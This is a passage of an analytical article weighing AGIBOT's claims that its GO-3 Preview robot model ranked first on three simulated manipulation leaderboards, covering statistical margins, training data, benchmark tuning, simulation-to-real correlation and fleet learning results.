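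GO-3 Preview may therefore have come first on one of these separate tracks with a score above 50%. Or it may have led the main leaderboard with a lower score, and AGIBOT's entry above 50% was another system. In that case, GO-3 Preview's success rate would have been roughly between 32% and 36%, since VPP2, the main leaderboard's leader in early October, had 32.26%. The first explanation fits RoboDojo's rules better, because the official verified leaderboard requires a public release and AGIBOT had not released the model.

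For the same reason, GO-3 Preview's result could not have counted as a verified entry under the July rules when AGIBOT announced it, and outsiders can't reproduce it until the company releases the model and code.

In June 2026 the Chinese company Spirit AI announced that its model Spirit v1.6 had come first on another leaderboard, RoboArena, and on the same day announced 1.5 billion yuan in new funding. According to DoNews's *揭秘具身智能的榜单生意链* (2026), people in the industry then went through the 310 public evaluation records and found that 72% of them came from two accounts. One of these accounts had tested the model 179 times and given it a win rate of 97%, while NVIDIA had tested it 21 times and recorded no wins. RoboArena removed the suspicious data, and the model disappeared from the main ranking. Entrants can't inflate a RoboDojo result in this way, because the organisers calculate the scores.

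AGIBOT also doesn't say whether its claim refers to simulation or physical robots. It almost certainly refers to simulation, since AGIBOT's entry in Gao and colleagues' table is a simulated result.

Scores for RoboDojo's five abilities could show where GO-3 Preview is strong, but AGIBOT's figures for these are missing too. The Memory score would be the most interesting. GE-Act 2.0's planner works from the current camera pictures, which would be a serious handicap on Memory tasks. A model that failed every Memory episode would need to average more than 62.5% on the other four abilities to exceed 50% overall, and skilled human operators scored only 64% on Precision, one of those four. If GO-3 Preview did exceed 50%, AGIBOT probably gave it some form of memory, either inside the model or through a framework such as Genie Master.

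### The RoboTwin and RoboColiseum scores

On RoboTwin, GE-Act 2.0 is the best guide to what GO-3 Preview might have scored. If GO-3 Preview did about as well as GE-Act 2.0, which scored 88.5% in the Easy setting, it would be about 11 points ahead of Fast-WAM's score from August. That is a comfortable margin, but other entrants had more than two months to improve on Fast-WAM before AGIBOT's announcement. In claiming first place, AGIBOT also didn't say whether GO-3 Preview led in both settings.

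GO-3 Preview may not have the highest published RoboTwin score. Wizwand's *bimanual robotic manipulation*, a collection of published results, lists LingBot-VA at 94.18% in the Easy setting and 93.56% in the Hard one. These figures appear to cover only the shortest tasks. The small difference between the settings also suggests that LingBot-VA trained on randomized scenes, which the official protocol doesn't allow as a substitute for tidy demonstrations. Both models could be called "first on RoboTwin", GO-3 Preview on the official leaderboard and LingBot-VA in Wizwand's table of research papers.

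RoboColiseum gives the firmest minimum for GO-3 Preview's score because its organisers published a full ranking nine days before AGIBOT's event. If no other entry had moved up by the event, GO-3 Preview scored more than Paimon's 77.54 and led HiDream-O1-Embodied by more than 0.62 points, Claude Opus 5.5 by more than 1.26 and GPT-6 Astra by more than 1.55. Its lead over Paimon is unknown and could be only a few hundredths of a point.

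The total can also hide weaknesses. If it is a plain average of the four parts, and GO-3 Preview matched the October comparison's best specialist policy on General Manipulation (66.13), then GO-3 Preview would have needed to average about 81.3 on Instruction Following, Spatial Reasoning and Robustness to pass Paimon. Opus, which was not built to control robots, averaged about 86 on those three. GO-3 Preview could therefore have come first overall while understanding instructions and spatial relations less well than Opus.

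GO-3 Preview's two closest rivals on RoboColiseum, Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied, are specialist policies. HiDream-O1-Embodied also relies on predicting how a scene will change, so comparing its Robustness score with GO-3 Preview's would be useful. GO-3 Preview may have inherited GE-Act 2.0's weakness with new backgrounds.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

网易 singles out RoboDojo as the test on which GO-3 Preview beat GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models. Astra competed in the Agent track, which 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* describes as a test of whole systems. The model looks at the scene, decides what to do and calls software tools that operate the robot, so the score depends on those tools as well as on the model, as it does with Agent2Act on RoboColiseum.

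By 19 October, Astra had a task score of 28.97 on this track, and GO-3 Preview probably led it by a wide margin. If GO-3 Preview's success rate was above 50%, its task score was above 50, because partial credit can only raise the score, and it led Astra by more than 21 points. If it led the main leaderboard instead, its task score was above VPP2's 39.26, and it led Astra by more than ten points. VPP2 had beaten Astra three weeks before AGIBOT's event, so GO-3 Preview was not the first specialist policy to do so.

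On RoboColiseum, Astra completed 4% of Precision episodes and 8.25% of Long-Horizon ones, and it never succeeded on 16 of the 42 tasks. The best policies in July had scored higher on both abilities, with 12.0% and 14.9%. Yet Astra's overall task score was more than twice that of July's leader, so it must have gained most of its points on tasks that test memory, unfamiliar requests and unfamiliar scenes. GO-3 Preview's advantage over Astra is likely to be greatest in tasks such as pushing tubes into a rack, and may be small or absent in tasks such as completing an equation.

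Astra, which was not built for robots, also outscored the best specialist policy of the time, although it had the help of its tools. That policy led in late August, just before OpenAI released Astra, with a task score of 24.90. Astra's result explains much of the alarm among robot companies that Yao Maoqing was addressing at AGIBOT's event.

According to 齐, Yao argued there that general-purpose models decide too slowly and cost too much to run for industrial work that needs quick, precise movements. Faster decisions give a specialist model an advantage in a factory. But RoboDojo's simulated clock stops while the model computes, so speed doesn't contribute to GO-3 Preview's lead over Astra.

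Yao said that all three leaderboards had been used to assess GPT-6, which implies that Astra also has a RoboTwin result. The launch reports don't include one, so the size of GO-3 Preview's lead over Astra on that test is unknown.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performs much better on physical robots than GPT-6 Astra. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a trial by the robotics company XDOF on its Ember-0 test, which has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts, and tied a knot in a rope. GO-3 Preview's win over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against GPT-6.2 Astra.

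Systems built around language models already lead some other tests by a wide margin. In NVIDIA's RoboLab ranking, an agent system called AMP1 succeeded in 86.0% of 3,000 episodes. The best entry of any other type, Lakeside, reached 51.0%.

### Eight leaders in five months

GO-3 Preview was at least the seventh entry to claim first place in RoboDojo's simulated tests since July. Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA led the first ranking on 3 July with a success rate of 8.8%. By 4 August, G0.5 led with 14.9%.

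DM0.5, a vision-language-action model from the Chinese company Dexmal, came next. 华龙网's *全球机器人“全科考试”放榜* (2026) reported on 25 August that the model had reached 19.34%, with a task score of 24.90. Most of its advantage came from Memory, where it scored 47.74 and the next-best model scored 13.37. With the next-best model's Memory score, DM0.5's overall score would have been almost seven points lower. In one Memory task, the robot covers a red, a green and a blue block with cups, then has to remember where each block is to uncover them in colour order. Dexmal has published the model's weights and training framework, so other laboratories can check how well it works.

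Simate took first place in September with a method called AutoResearch, in which people and AI work together to improve the robot model. According to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026), the company GenRobot supported the project with data infrastructure based on recordings of people at work. GenRobot tracks hand positions to within a centimetre, which makes the recordings more useful for teaching a robot to grasp. Gasgoo doesn't give Simate's score. If Simate was on the same list as DM0.5 and the next leader, its success rate was probably between 19% and 32%.

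The Chinese company RobotEra overtook Simate within about ten days. Its model VPP2, short for Video Prediction Policy, had a success rate of 32.26% and ranked first in Generalization, Precision and Memory, according to 高 (2026), in *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*. RobotEra used only the standard dataset and no AI agent to improve the model. This makes VPP2's result easier to interpret than Simate's or AGIBOT's, because other teams can train on the same demonstrations.

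Manifold AI then took first place on the Agent track with its WorldScape R²SI system. By 19 October the system had a success rate of 39.35% and a task score of 46.58. Its success rates on Precision and Long-Horizon tasks were 15.5% and 34.25%, about four times Astra's. It completed 35.83% of Generalization episodes, so its success rates on Memory and Open tasks averaged about 56%. In July, no policy had exceeded 1.7% on Open tasks.

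R²SI uses two agents. One carries out the task, either by following written instructions for a skill or by briefly handing control to a robot policy. The other then reviews the recordings and rewrites the instructions. In one task, the robot must push a T-shaped object into a target area within 600 steps. It first took 723, because it gripped the object at a bad angle, moved and turned it at the same time, and knocked it out of place when letting go. The second agent changed the instructions so that the robot moved the object before turning it and released it in stages. The next success took 596 steps, and further revisions cut this to 389. With the instructions frozen, the robot then completed three new layouts in 222, 312 and 256 steps.

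The results on the new layouts show that the system had learned a method and not just one set of movements. But it had also practised a task from the test itself, which may explain part of its lead over Astra.

AGIBOT announced GO-3 Preview's first place ten days later. By 1 December Manifold AI was first again, this time on the main leaderboard, with WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview. This model doesn't use an agent and can learn a new task from a single human demonstration without changing its weights. It keeps a record of what it has seen and which steps it has finished, then finds the matching point in the demonstration. It completed 62.22% of Memory episodes, which accounts for about a third of its overall figure, but averaged only about 29.5% on the other four abilities.

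These eight first places span 151 days, about one every three weeks. Some were on different tracks, so a company that announced a first place had not always overtaken the previous one. On the main leaderboard, the best success rate rose from 8.8% to 36.05%, still less than half of the human operators' 76%.

Such turnover is common in robotics. DoNews counted more than 20 active leaderboards in July and found that the lead on one of them, RoboChallenge Table30, had changed four times in half a year. The lead on RoboColiseum changed at least once in the nine days between the benchmark's October report and AGIBOT's event.

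GO-3 Preview may still lead RoboTwin and RoboColiseum, but its position on RoboColiseum looks more vulnerable. General-purpose models were close behind the leaders there in October and have since improved at handling objects, their main weakness. A newer one, if entered by its developers or RoboColiseum's organisers, could plausibly overtake GO-3 Preview.

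## Whether first place shows a better model

Even if we consider only simulated tasks, four premises have to hold before the three first places show that GO-3 Preview handles objects better than the models ranked below it:

1. Its lead on each test is too large to be luck.
2. The entrants competed on equal terms.
3. The tests measure ability and not familiarity with the test.
4. The three wins are three independent pieces of evidence.

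### How large a lead has to be

A success rate is an estimate, because the same model would get a slightly different result in a new set of episodes. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 episodes, whose true success rate could plausibly lie between 80.5% and 95.9%. With 1,030 episodes, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

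The *standard error* is the typical size of this luck. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* episodes, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

RoboDojo's simulated half has 2,100 episodes, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. (RoboDojo averages five abilities instead of pooling the episodes, but this barely changes the result.) Both models' scores have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 1.6 points. A lead has to be about twice that, or roughly 3 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level.

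This figure is cautious because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If a model succeeds in 90% of episodes on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, its overall rate is still 50%. But chance affects the result on each task less, so a lead of about 1.9 points would be enough.

RoboDojo also gives every model the same public layouts, so an awkwardly placed cup lowers both models' scores without changing the difference between them. This helps more when the two models often fail in the same episodes. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the necessary lead falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

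The three random seeds also help, because three independent runs make 6,300 episodes, which lowers the necessary lead from 3.1 points to 1.8 even without the benefit of shared layouts. But an entrant may submit a single trained model and have the organisers run it three times. If the robot makes nearly the same movements each time, the second and third runs add little information, and the necessary lead stays closer to 3 points.

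The computer running the simulation matters less. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on three graphics cards of the same type, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 0.5 points. But all three policies had success rates below 7% on the July leaderboard, and scores near 50% can vary more.

AGIBOT's own margins are unknown, but we can apply the same calculation to the gaps between other models.

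| Comparison | Lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, July: Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA over Spatial Forcing | 0.8 points | About 1.0 |
| RoboDojo, main leaderboard: WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview over VPP2 | 3.8 points | 1.7 to 2.9 |
| RoboColiseum: Paimon over HiDream-O1-Embodied | 0.6 points | About 2.1 |
| RoboColiseum: Paimon over GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 points | About 2.1 |
| RoboTwin, Easy: GE-Act 2.0 over Fast-WAM | 10.7 points | About 1.5 |

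The RoboColiseum rows assume 3,000 episodes per model, about one for each of the benchmark's task variations. On that assumption, the top four models in the October table that 机器之心 published were statistically tied, and GO-3 Preview would have needed a total of about 79.7 to be clearly better than Paimon.

On RoboDojo, GO-3 Preview would have needed between 52% and 53.5% to be clearly ahead of a rival at 50.35%. If it instead led the main leaderboard with 32% to 36%, its lead over VPP2 could have been anything from negligible to convincing. Of the three first places, the one on RoboTwin is the least likely to be due to luck, if GO-3 Preview did about as well there as GE-Act 2.0 did in AGIBOT's own tests and no stronger rival had entered since August.

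Organisers can show this uncertainty. NVIDIA's RoboLab ranking lists each policy's successes and episodes, and gives some close entries the same rank. HiDream-O1-Embodied shares seventh place with two other policies, all with success rates between 39.0% and 39.9%. Two more share sixth place with 42.3% and 42.9%. Even these ranks separate the policies too strictly, because with 1,200 episodes each, they would need to be about 3.9 points apart to justify different ranks. Readers can work this out from the counts RoboLab publishes, but not from the hea­dline claim "first on three leaderboards".

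### Whether the terms were equal

The entrants had very different amounts of training data. AGIBOT trained GE-Act 2.0 on 30,000 hours of recordings before preparing it for any particular test, while RoboDojo's simulated demonstrations total about 21 hours. Data probably explain some of the results on other leaderboards too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay comparing three other rankings, attributes Pi0.5's long stay near the top partly to its tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data.

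Whether this is unfair depends on what we want to know. A shopkeeper who buys a robot benefits from the training data as well as the model, and has no reason to discount it. An engineer deciding whether to copy GO-3 Preview's design needs to know whether the first places came from the design or the data, and the ranking can't show which. The first places therefore support the claim that AGIBOT has trained a strong model more than the claim that predicting future pictures is a better method.

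Tuning for a particular test is harder to defend, because the buyer may get nothing from it. Simate's AutoResearch system, which Gasgoo credits for the company's first place on RoboDojo, may be an example. If the system tries changes and keeps those that raise the RoboDojo score, some of the improvement will be specific to RoboDojo. AGIBOT may have tuned GO-3 Preview in a similar way, or tuned it much less.

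Using a separate copy of a model for each task doesn't guarantee a high rank. ACT and SmolVLA entered RoboDojo's July ranking this way and came 22nd and 18th out of 30, with success rates of 0.3% and 0.9%. Both are small networks, so their results don't show whether separate copies would help a model like GO-3 Preview.

Entrants that submit repeatedly also have an advantage. Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions of a model, runs each of them once on RoboDojo and publishes the best result. With success rates near 50%, that result will be about 1.7 points too high on average, because the company picked the luckiest run. If each result is the average of three independent runs, the excess is about one point. RoboDojo's July rules let companies test privately as often as they like, and RoboColiseum can return results within half an hour, so trying ten versions isn't hard on either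 platform.

Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, another simulated robot contest, instructs entrants to report the prescribed attempt at each task, not the best of several. That prevents the simplest kind of selection, but a company could still try many versions of its model before submitting one.

On RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra competed without task-specific help against policies trained to control robots. A win over Astra shows that training for robot control still gave an advantage in October, but it doesn't show which model would do better if both were prepared the same way.

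We have only indirect evidence of how much preparation could raise scores. 雷峰网 reported that Manifold AI's R²SI system, which had practised, beat Astra by 17.6 points on RoboDojo's Agent track. But R²SI could also use a robot policy. Artificial Analysis' humanoid test gives every model the same practice, so it is fairer in this respect.

The newest general-purpose models may have been trained to control robots. Playground compared the robot-control ratings of 21 language models with their results on coding tests. The two usually rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which makes sense because these models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding results, which on Playground's scale makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times as high. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models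 for robot use, though it can't confirm this from public results. GPT-6 Astra came out before this jump, so it probably competed without such training.

### Ability or familiarity

A model tested in the simulator that produced its training data may score well partly because it has come to depend on that simulator's regularities. The simulator draws every scene with the same shading and takes its objects from the same library, so this can happen without anyone intending it. NVIDIA's researchers go further and argue that a high score in such a test shows only that the model has memorised the setup. That is too strong for RoboTwin and RoboDojo, where objects start in different places and a robot that simply replayed a recorded movement would usually miss its target.

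RoboDojo's Generalization tasks measure this dependence by comparing standard scenes with changed ones. The changed scenes have up to 25 stray objects on the table, compared with at most ten in RoboTwin. Of the 30 policies in the July ranking, 29 lost between 65% and 100% of their task score in the changed scenes, and the median loss was about 90%. The other policy scored only 0.03 out of 100 in the standard scene, so its score could hardly fall.

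The order changed too. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored highest in the standard scenes but came seventh in the changed ones, behind two policies that ranked tenth and 13th overall. Its first place would have been a poor reason to choose it for unfamiliar kitchens.

The policies lost most of their score because they depended on the familiar setting. Cluttered tables are also harder, but probably not by nearly enough to explain the fall. Human operators succeeded in 87.8% of the Generalization episodes. If half of their episodes took place in changed scenes, as for the policies, they must have succeeded in at least 75% of those, even if they never failed in the standard scenes.

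Success rates can also drop sharply on new tasks. 环球网 reports Manifold AI's comparison of two kinds of model after 250,000 training steps. A vision-language-action model succeeded in 62% of attempts at tasks it had trained on and 28% at new ones. Manifold AI's own type of model, which learns a new task from a single human demonstration, fell from 88% to 66%. The company was reporting on its own method, so the figures may overstate its advantage, but even its model's success rate fell by 22 percentage points.

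The wording of instructions also affects performance. NVIDIA's researchers gave policies vague, normal and very specific versions of the same instructions on RoboLab. Vague instructions consistently led to failures, and too much detail sometimes lowered performance.

RoboDojo's hidden layouts only partly answer the objection. They use the same simulator and tasks as the public layouts, so testing on them can't show whether a model is generally familiar with that simulator or those tasks.

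They can also miss tuning to the public layouts. If both sets have 2,100 episodes and the model succeeds about half the time, a difference of less than about 3 points between the public and hidden scores isn't statistically significant and would pass. If the hidden set has only 420 episodes, a difference of 5 points would also pass. Because the organisers rank entries by the public layouts, an entrant could gain a convincing lead from tuning alone and still pass the check.

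The Open tasks, which have no demonstrations to copy, are a better safeguard. GO-3 Preview's score on them would be more informative than its rank. If it led the main leaderboard with 32% to 36% overall, it could have failed every Open task while averaging 40% to 45% on the other four abilities.

A model that scored zero on the Open tasks would be hard to get above 50% overall, because it would have to average more than 62.5% on the other four categories. A score above 50% would so be fairly good evidence that the model can do some things it wasn't shown, unless AGIBOT recorded its own demonstrations of the Open tasks.

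An episode can be scored as a success even if the robot makes a mistake. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did, but it also threw in an orange. The scoring program counted the episode as a success because all the bottles were in the bin.

### One piece of evidence or three

Three first places are good evidence against luck. If GO-3 Preview were exactly as good as its closest rival on each test, it would have only a one in eight chance of coming first on all three. Each test uses separate episodes, so a lucky grasp on RoboTwin doesn't raise the score on RoboDojo.

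The three first places are much weaker protection against an advantage that carries over from test to test. In an invented example, a better model has a 60% chance of winning any one test, and a model that isn't better has a 20% chance. The better model is then three times as likely to win one test, and 27 times as likely to win three if the results are independent.

Suppose instead that one in ten of the models that aren't better trained so much in simulation that it wins each test 90% of the time. The others win about 12% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. Three wins then favour the model being better by only 2.9 to one, so they are no stronger evidence than a single win was before.

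RoboTwin and RoboDojo share several authors, including Tianxing Chen, Yao Mu, Mingyu Ding and Ping Luo, and the same researchers tend to make the same choices. Both tests use a two-armed robot with three cameras, a fixed set of demonstrations, and random clutter and lighting to represent an unfamiliar place. A model whose design suits one test therefore has an advantage on the other. The shared authorship is no reason to suspect favouritism towards AGIBOT, and RoboDojo's rules keep companies out of the official evaluation.

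RoboColiseum has different organisers, but its tasks probably come from AGIBOT's own simulator, which makes a win by AGIBOT less surprising. The results behind AGIBOT's claim almost certainly all come from simulation, so handling simulated images and simulated contact well could have helped the model win all three.

The benchmarks also differ. RoboTwin runs on the SAPIEN physics engine and RoboDojo on Isaac Sim, and they use different robots. Chen and colleagues count 24 skills in RoboDojo's tasks and 13 in RoboTwin's. RoboDojo also tests memory and unfamiliar requests, which RoboTwin barely tests, and RoboColiseum gives much more weight to understanding instructions.

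The results confirm that these differences affect how models rank. Fast-WAM came 14th on RoboDojo in July but led RoboTwin's Easy ranking in August. RDT beat ACT in RoboTwin's 2025 results but lost to it on RoboDojo, though Pi0 beat them both each time. If the tests all measured the same thing, we would expect the order to change much less. Winning all three is therefore harder than winning one, and GO-3 Preview deserves some credit for doing so. The essay on robotics leaderboards found no model that dominated all three of the rankings it compared.

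Another possible explanation for that finding, which also applies to GO-3 Preview, is that different leaderboards attract different entrants. Spirit's model, near the top of RoboArena at the time, wasn't on RoboLab, according to the essay. GO-3 Preview's closest known rival was also a different model on each test. It may have beaten each rival once, on the test that suited that rival best, or it may have faced a weaker field on each test than it would have in a single contest with all of them.

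A model's rank can depend heavily on the test and on the other models in the ranking. HiDream-O1-Embodied was second on RoboColiseum in October, less than a point behind the leader, but it shares seventh place on RoboLab, where its success rate is less than half that of the leading system. GO-3 Preview doesn't appear in the RoboLab ranking.

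## Whether the scores predict work on real robots

Even if GO-3 Preview is better in simulation than every model it beat, it may not keep that lead on a physical robot, where a cup can slip in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites performance losses of as much as 24–30% when policies move from simulation to the real world, and attributes them to differences in contact physics, in how scenes look and in how objects move. If every model lost the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so the value of GO-3 Preview's first places to a buyer depends on whether simulation ranks models in the same order as tests on real robots would.

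### A correlation of 89.5%

RoboColiseum's organisers ran more than a dozen tasks 50 to 100 times each, both in simulation and on real robots. They fitted a straight line to the pairs of results and got a correlation of 89.5%.

The usual measure of such a relationship is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²),

where *x*ᵢ is the simulated success rate on task *i*, *y*ᵢ the real one, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all tasks. If all the points lie on a rising straight line, *r* is 1. If 89.5% is *r* itself, the line accounts for about 80% of the variation in the real results. If it is the share of variation, *r* is about 0.95.

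The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 13 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for an *r* of 0.895 is about 0.68 to 0.97. The success rates used to calculate it are uncertain too, since a rate near 50% over 50 runs could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

The larger problem is that a correlation across tasks doesn't measure differences between models. In this invented example, two models attempt the same four tasks in simulation and on a physical robot.

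| Task | Model A, simulated | Model A, real | Model B, simulated | Model B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 90% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Lift a pot | 70% | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| Stock a shelf | 50% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Pour a drink | 30% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 60% | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |

For each model, the simulated and real results lie exactly on a straight line, so *r* is 1. But model A leads by 10 points in simulation, while model B leads by 7.5 points on the physical robot. Pooling all eight pairs gives an *r* of 0.91, which is higher than RoboColiseum's figure even though the models' order is reversed on the physical robot.

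This can happen because pouring a drink is harder than picking up a block, both in simulation and on a real robot. These differences in difficulty produce most of the correlation, whichever model does the tasks. Model A may depend on the simulator's clean images or simplified friction, and its scores may fall more than another model's when those change, but that drop barely affects a task-by-task correlation.

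Yang and colleagues mention a measure that does reflect the wrong ordering, called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each model, it takes the largest gap in real-robot scores between that model and any other that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these gaps over all the models. In the example the result is 7.5 points, and it would be zero if simulation had ranked the two models correctly.

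### Rankings that follow a physical test

NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with ratings on RoboArena, where laboratories test policies on physical robots. Because this comparison is between models, it is directly relevant to whether ranking first in simulation predicts performance on real robots.

Success rates on RoboLab run from 3.4% to 86.0%. Over a range that wide, a simulator can separate strong models from weak ones and still rank similar models in the wrong order. NVIDIA uses the word "strongly" without giving a coefficient. RoboArena is also an imperfect standard, since its organisers had to remove suspicious records after Spirit AI's first place in June.

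RoboLab's result also doesn't show whether scores in other simulators predict performance on real robots. RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboColiseum have different scenes, robots and physics settings, so each needs its own comparison. RoboDojo comes closest because it includes tests on real robots, but its simulated and real tasks don't match, and InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th in simulation and second on the real robots.

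AGIBOT reports an even higher figure for its own simulator, Genie Sim. On 28 October, the day before the company announced GO-3 Preview, 第一财经's *智元升级Genie Sim仿真平台，攻克柔性仿真行业难题* (2026) relayed AGIBOT's claim of a 96.7% correlation between task performance in the simulator and on physical robots. AGIBOT concludes that simulator results map directly onto real robots. The figure can't support that conclusion without details of the tasks, models and number of trials behind it. Even a perfect correlation can accompany a large drop, as in the invented example, where the fall was from 60% to 37.5%.

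The Genie Sim upgrade that came with the figure could still matter, because RoboColiseum's tasks probably come from Genie Sim. It improves the simulation of soft objects and complicated contact, which simulators handle badly. But the upgrade came after RoboColiseum's October ranking, and the benchmark may not have adopted it yet.

AGIBOT also advertises more than 100,000 simulated scenarios for evaluation. Using many scenarios makes a score depend less on luck, but it doesn't correct an error that all the scenarios share, such as simulated fingertips that grip slightly better than real ones.

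According to AGIBOT, its earlier model GO-2 succeeded in 82.9% of real-world tests after training only on simulated data from Genie Sim. This is good evidence that skills learned in the simulator work outside it. It doesn't show whether a rival model would have done better in the same tests, so it doesn't establish that rankings in simulation hold on real robots.

### GO-3 Preview on physical robots

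AGIBOT's most relevant evidence is a 100-task test in which GO-3 Preview's success rate reached 73.2% without extra training for the tasks. The test probably used physical robots, because a very similar test of GE-Act 2.0 did. If so, GO-3 Preview succeeds fairly often at a wide range of real tasks, but the test can't confirm its ranking because it included no rival models.

Two other results come from convenience stores. 齐 reports that when a hook obstructed the robot's work, the system developed a new strategy and its single-attempt success rate rose from 20% to over 80%. 张 relays a rise from 28.6% to 85.7% within days. These may describe the same trial, since 85.7% is "over 80%", though 28.6% doesn't match 20% well.

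Neither report gives the number of attempts or the amount of human help. If the robot made only seven attempts a day, luck would produce a rise at least as large as the second rise about one time in twenty. An improvement within days is plausible, but a shopkeeper would want to see a few hundred attempts before relying on the 85.7%.

Both results also come from a robot that had practised in the shop. The leaderboards test a model at a single point in time, but a robot that starts at 28.6% and improves quickly could soon be more useful than one that starts at 50% and doesn't improve.

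### How a fleet learns from its failures

AGIBOT attributes such improvement to *Collective Experience Learning* (CEL), which it developed with Tsinghua University and the computing company Infinigence. Many robots do the same job, a central computer pools their recordings, and the improved policy goes back to all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the technical paper, describes the method.

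To train the robots, people first steer them through the task to record demonstrations. The robots then try it themselves, and a person takes over whenever one goes wrong, which adds recordings of how to correct the mistake. Later in training, people only mark each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

A mark of "failure" on an attempt lasting three minutes gives no hint of which movement was at fault. The researchers therefore take up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and search the successful attempts for moments that look similar. They describe each moment *t* by its camera features *h* and its joint positions *s*, scaled to equal length so that neither dominates:

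*z*ₜ = [*h*ₜ / ‖*h*ₜ‖ ; *s*ₜ / ‖*s*ₜ‖].

The search lines up the *M* frames of the failed clip with frames of a successful attempt, in the same order, and calculates the average distance

*c* = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*z*ᵢ(failure) − *z*ₚ₍ᵢ₎(success)‖,

where *p*(*i*) is the frame matched to frame *i*. The clip may match a successful stretch that is up to twice as long, because two robots rarely work at exactly the same pace. The researchers typically keep the ten closest matches, add about a second on each side, and make the policy practise those stretches more often.

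If a robot jams a charger against the edge of its slot in a phone box, the search finds other robots that held a charger in nearly the same position and inserted it successfully. The policy then trains on their movements. The failed attempt is used only to select those examples, and the policy never imitates it.

The researchers tested the method on five jobs with AGIBOT's G2 robot. Each success rate comes from 120 trials without human help, on two robots that had not contributed training data.

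| Job | Robots in training | After human demonstrations and corrections | After learning from the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

These are strong results. On the phone box task, the policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 94.1% to 99.5%. Six people who did the same job by steering the robot succeeded in 75% of trials. A worker packing the box by hand would presumably be much harder to beat.

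The choice of training recordings matters. In a smaller trial with 16 robots, the policy packed the phone box in 86.7% of attempts. When the researchers trained it on all the successful recordings equally, the success rate was only 64.2%, lower than before the fleet learning began. Training a policy on its own successes evidently isn't enough if most of them cover the easy parts.

Results also varied with fleet size. Data from eight robots made the policy worse on the phone box and the stool, while data from 96 robots produced the best result on the phone box. But every robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also made far more recordings. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots would do as well as 96 if they worked six times as long.

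齐 reports AGIBOT's version of the result as a rise from around 50% to 98% with 100 robots. The 98% matches the phone box job, but its policy had already reached 79.2% when the fleet learning started. The 50% may refer to an earlier stage. Across the five jobs, demonstrations alone gave an average of 36.3%, and human corrections raised it to 81.0%. If the 50% does refer to an earlier stage, much of the rise came from people taking over from the robots to correct them.

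People still had work to do afterwards. 郑's *从人工示教到同伴经验复用* reports that the fleet made 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run, between mid-morning and early evening. That is about 100 per robot, and after each one a person had to judge the outcome and unpack the box. In a factory, the next box arrives by itself and an inspection station may be able to judge the result, but a shop has no such routine.

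The most important detail for the leaderboards is that the researchers used Pi0, developed by Physical Intelligence, and not GO-3 Preview. Another version of Pi0 ranks 20th out of 21 on RoboLab, with a success rate of 5.0%, but the researchers' version became very reliable with enough practice at one job. GO-3 Preview might have the advantage of learning faster or from fewer robots, but none of the three leaderboards measures that.

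AGIBOT (2026) has made it easier for others to study the question. The recordings it released in August include 1,369 failed attempts by robots alongside 1,024 successful ones. (These counts describe a collection of recordings and shouldn't be read as a success rate.)

### The tablet line

AGIBOT's most impressive reliability figures come from a Longcheer (龙旗) factory in Nanchang, where G2 robots load and unload tablets at testing stations. AGIBOT says they worked for eight hours without a failure during a live stream in April 2026. A later stream covered six days. 齐 gives the totals as 64,828 operations and 17,625 tablets in more than 60 hours, at 22.5 seconds per piece, about the pace of a human worker.

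In July, 董 reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* that AGIBOT puts the success rate over the six days at 99.99%. At that rate, that many operations would include between four and nine failures.

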